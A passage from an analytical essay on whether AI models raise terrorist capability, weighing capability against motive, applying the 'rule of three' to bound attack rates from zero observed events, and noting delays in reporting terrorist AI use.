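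The disagreement is partly about what has held terrorists back. Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, thinks mass-casualty attacks have been rare more because terrorists lacked the ability than because they lacked the motive. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) gives more weight to motive, since a group that depends on local people for recruits and money risks losing both if it kills indiscriminately. It also says such attacks require materials and organisation, which a chatbot can't supply. The Nigerian interviews give some support to each view. Some former members were open to mass-casualty weapons, but the factions had used AI only for conventional ones.

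### What a low count can rule out

Suppose that an event happens at a steady average rate and that nobody has seen it during a period of observation. The highest rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95 per cent level, is roughly:

3 ÷ years of observation

In the 35 years that the BICC list covers, nobody used a portable missile to bring down an airliner in a country at peace. When no events have been observed, dividing three by the number of years gives an approximate 95% upper limit on the annual rate, which here is about 0.09, or one every 12 years. The weights of the open model GLM-5.3 have been public for about three months, so even if no terrorist attack has depended on it so far, the same formula gives an upper limit of about 12 a year.

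Assuming a steady rate is also more reasonable for missiles than for AI models. The SA-7 that attackers fired in 2002 was a 1960s design, so the earlier record was a fair guide to what it could do. A record of attacks from 2023 to 2025 covers much weaker models than those a group can download now.

Reports of AI use arrive late, too. Foreign trainers were teaching Boko Haram commanders to use AI from 2023, but Juelich's study came out only in July 2026. In *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, Wells (2025) tried to explain why terrorists were adopting AI relatively slowly. As late as May 2026, Glazzard and colleagues cited an unpublished paper by the terrorism scholar Thomas Hegghammer, who had observed that jihadists did not appear to be using generative AI.

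A short record doesn't justify believing every warning, and the sceptics are right that resources used to guard against an imagined attack can't be used to stop real ones. Cyberterrorism may be the best test of the two views. According to Obama, al-Qaeda had spoken of wanting to attack computer networks, and open models now supply much of the skill such attacks need. If lack of skill was the main obstacle, terrorist groups should start to carry out destructive cyberattacks over the next few years. If they don't, they probably still find a knife or a bomb more useful.
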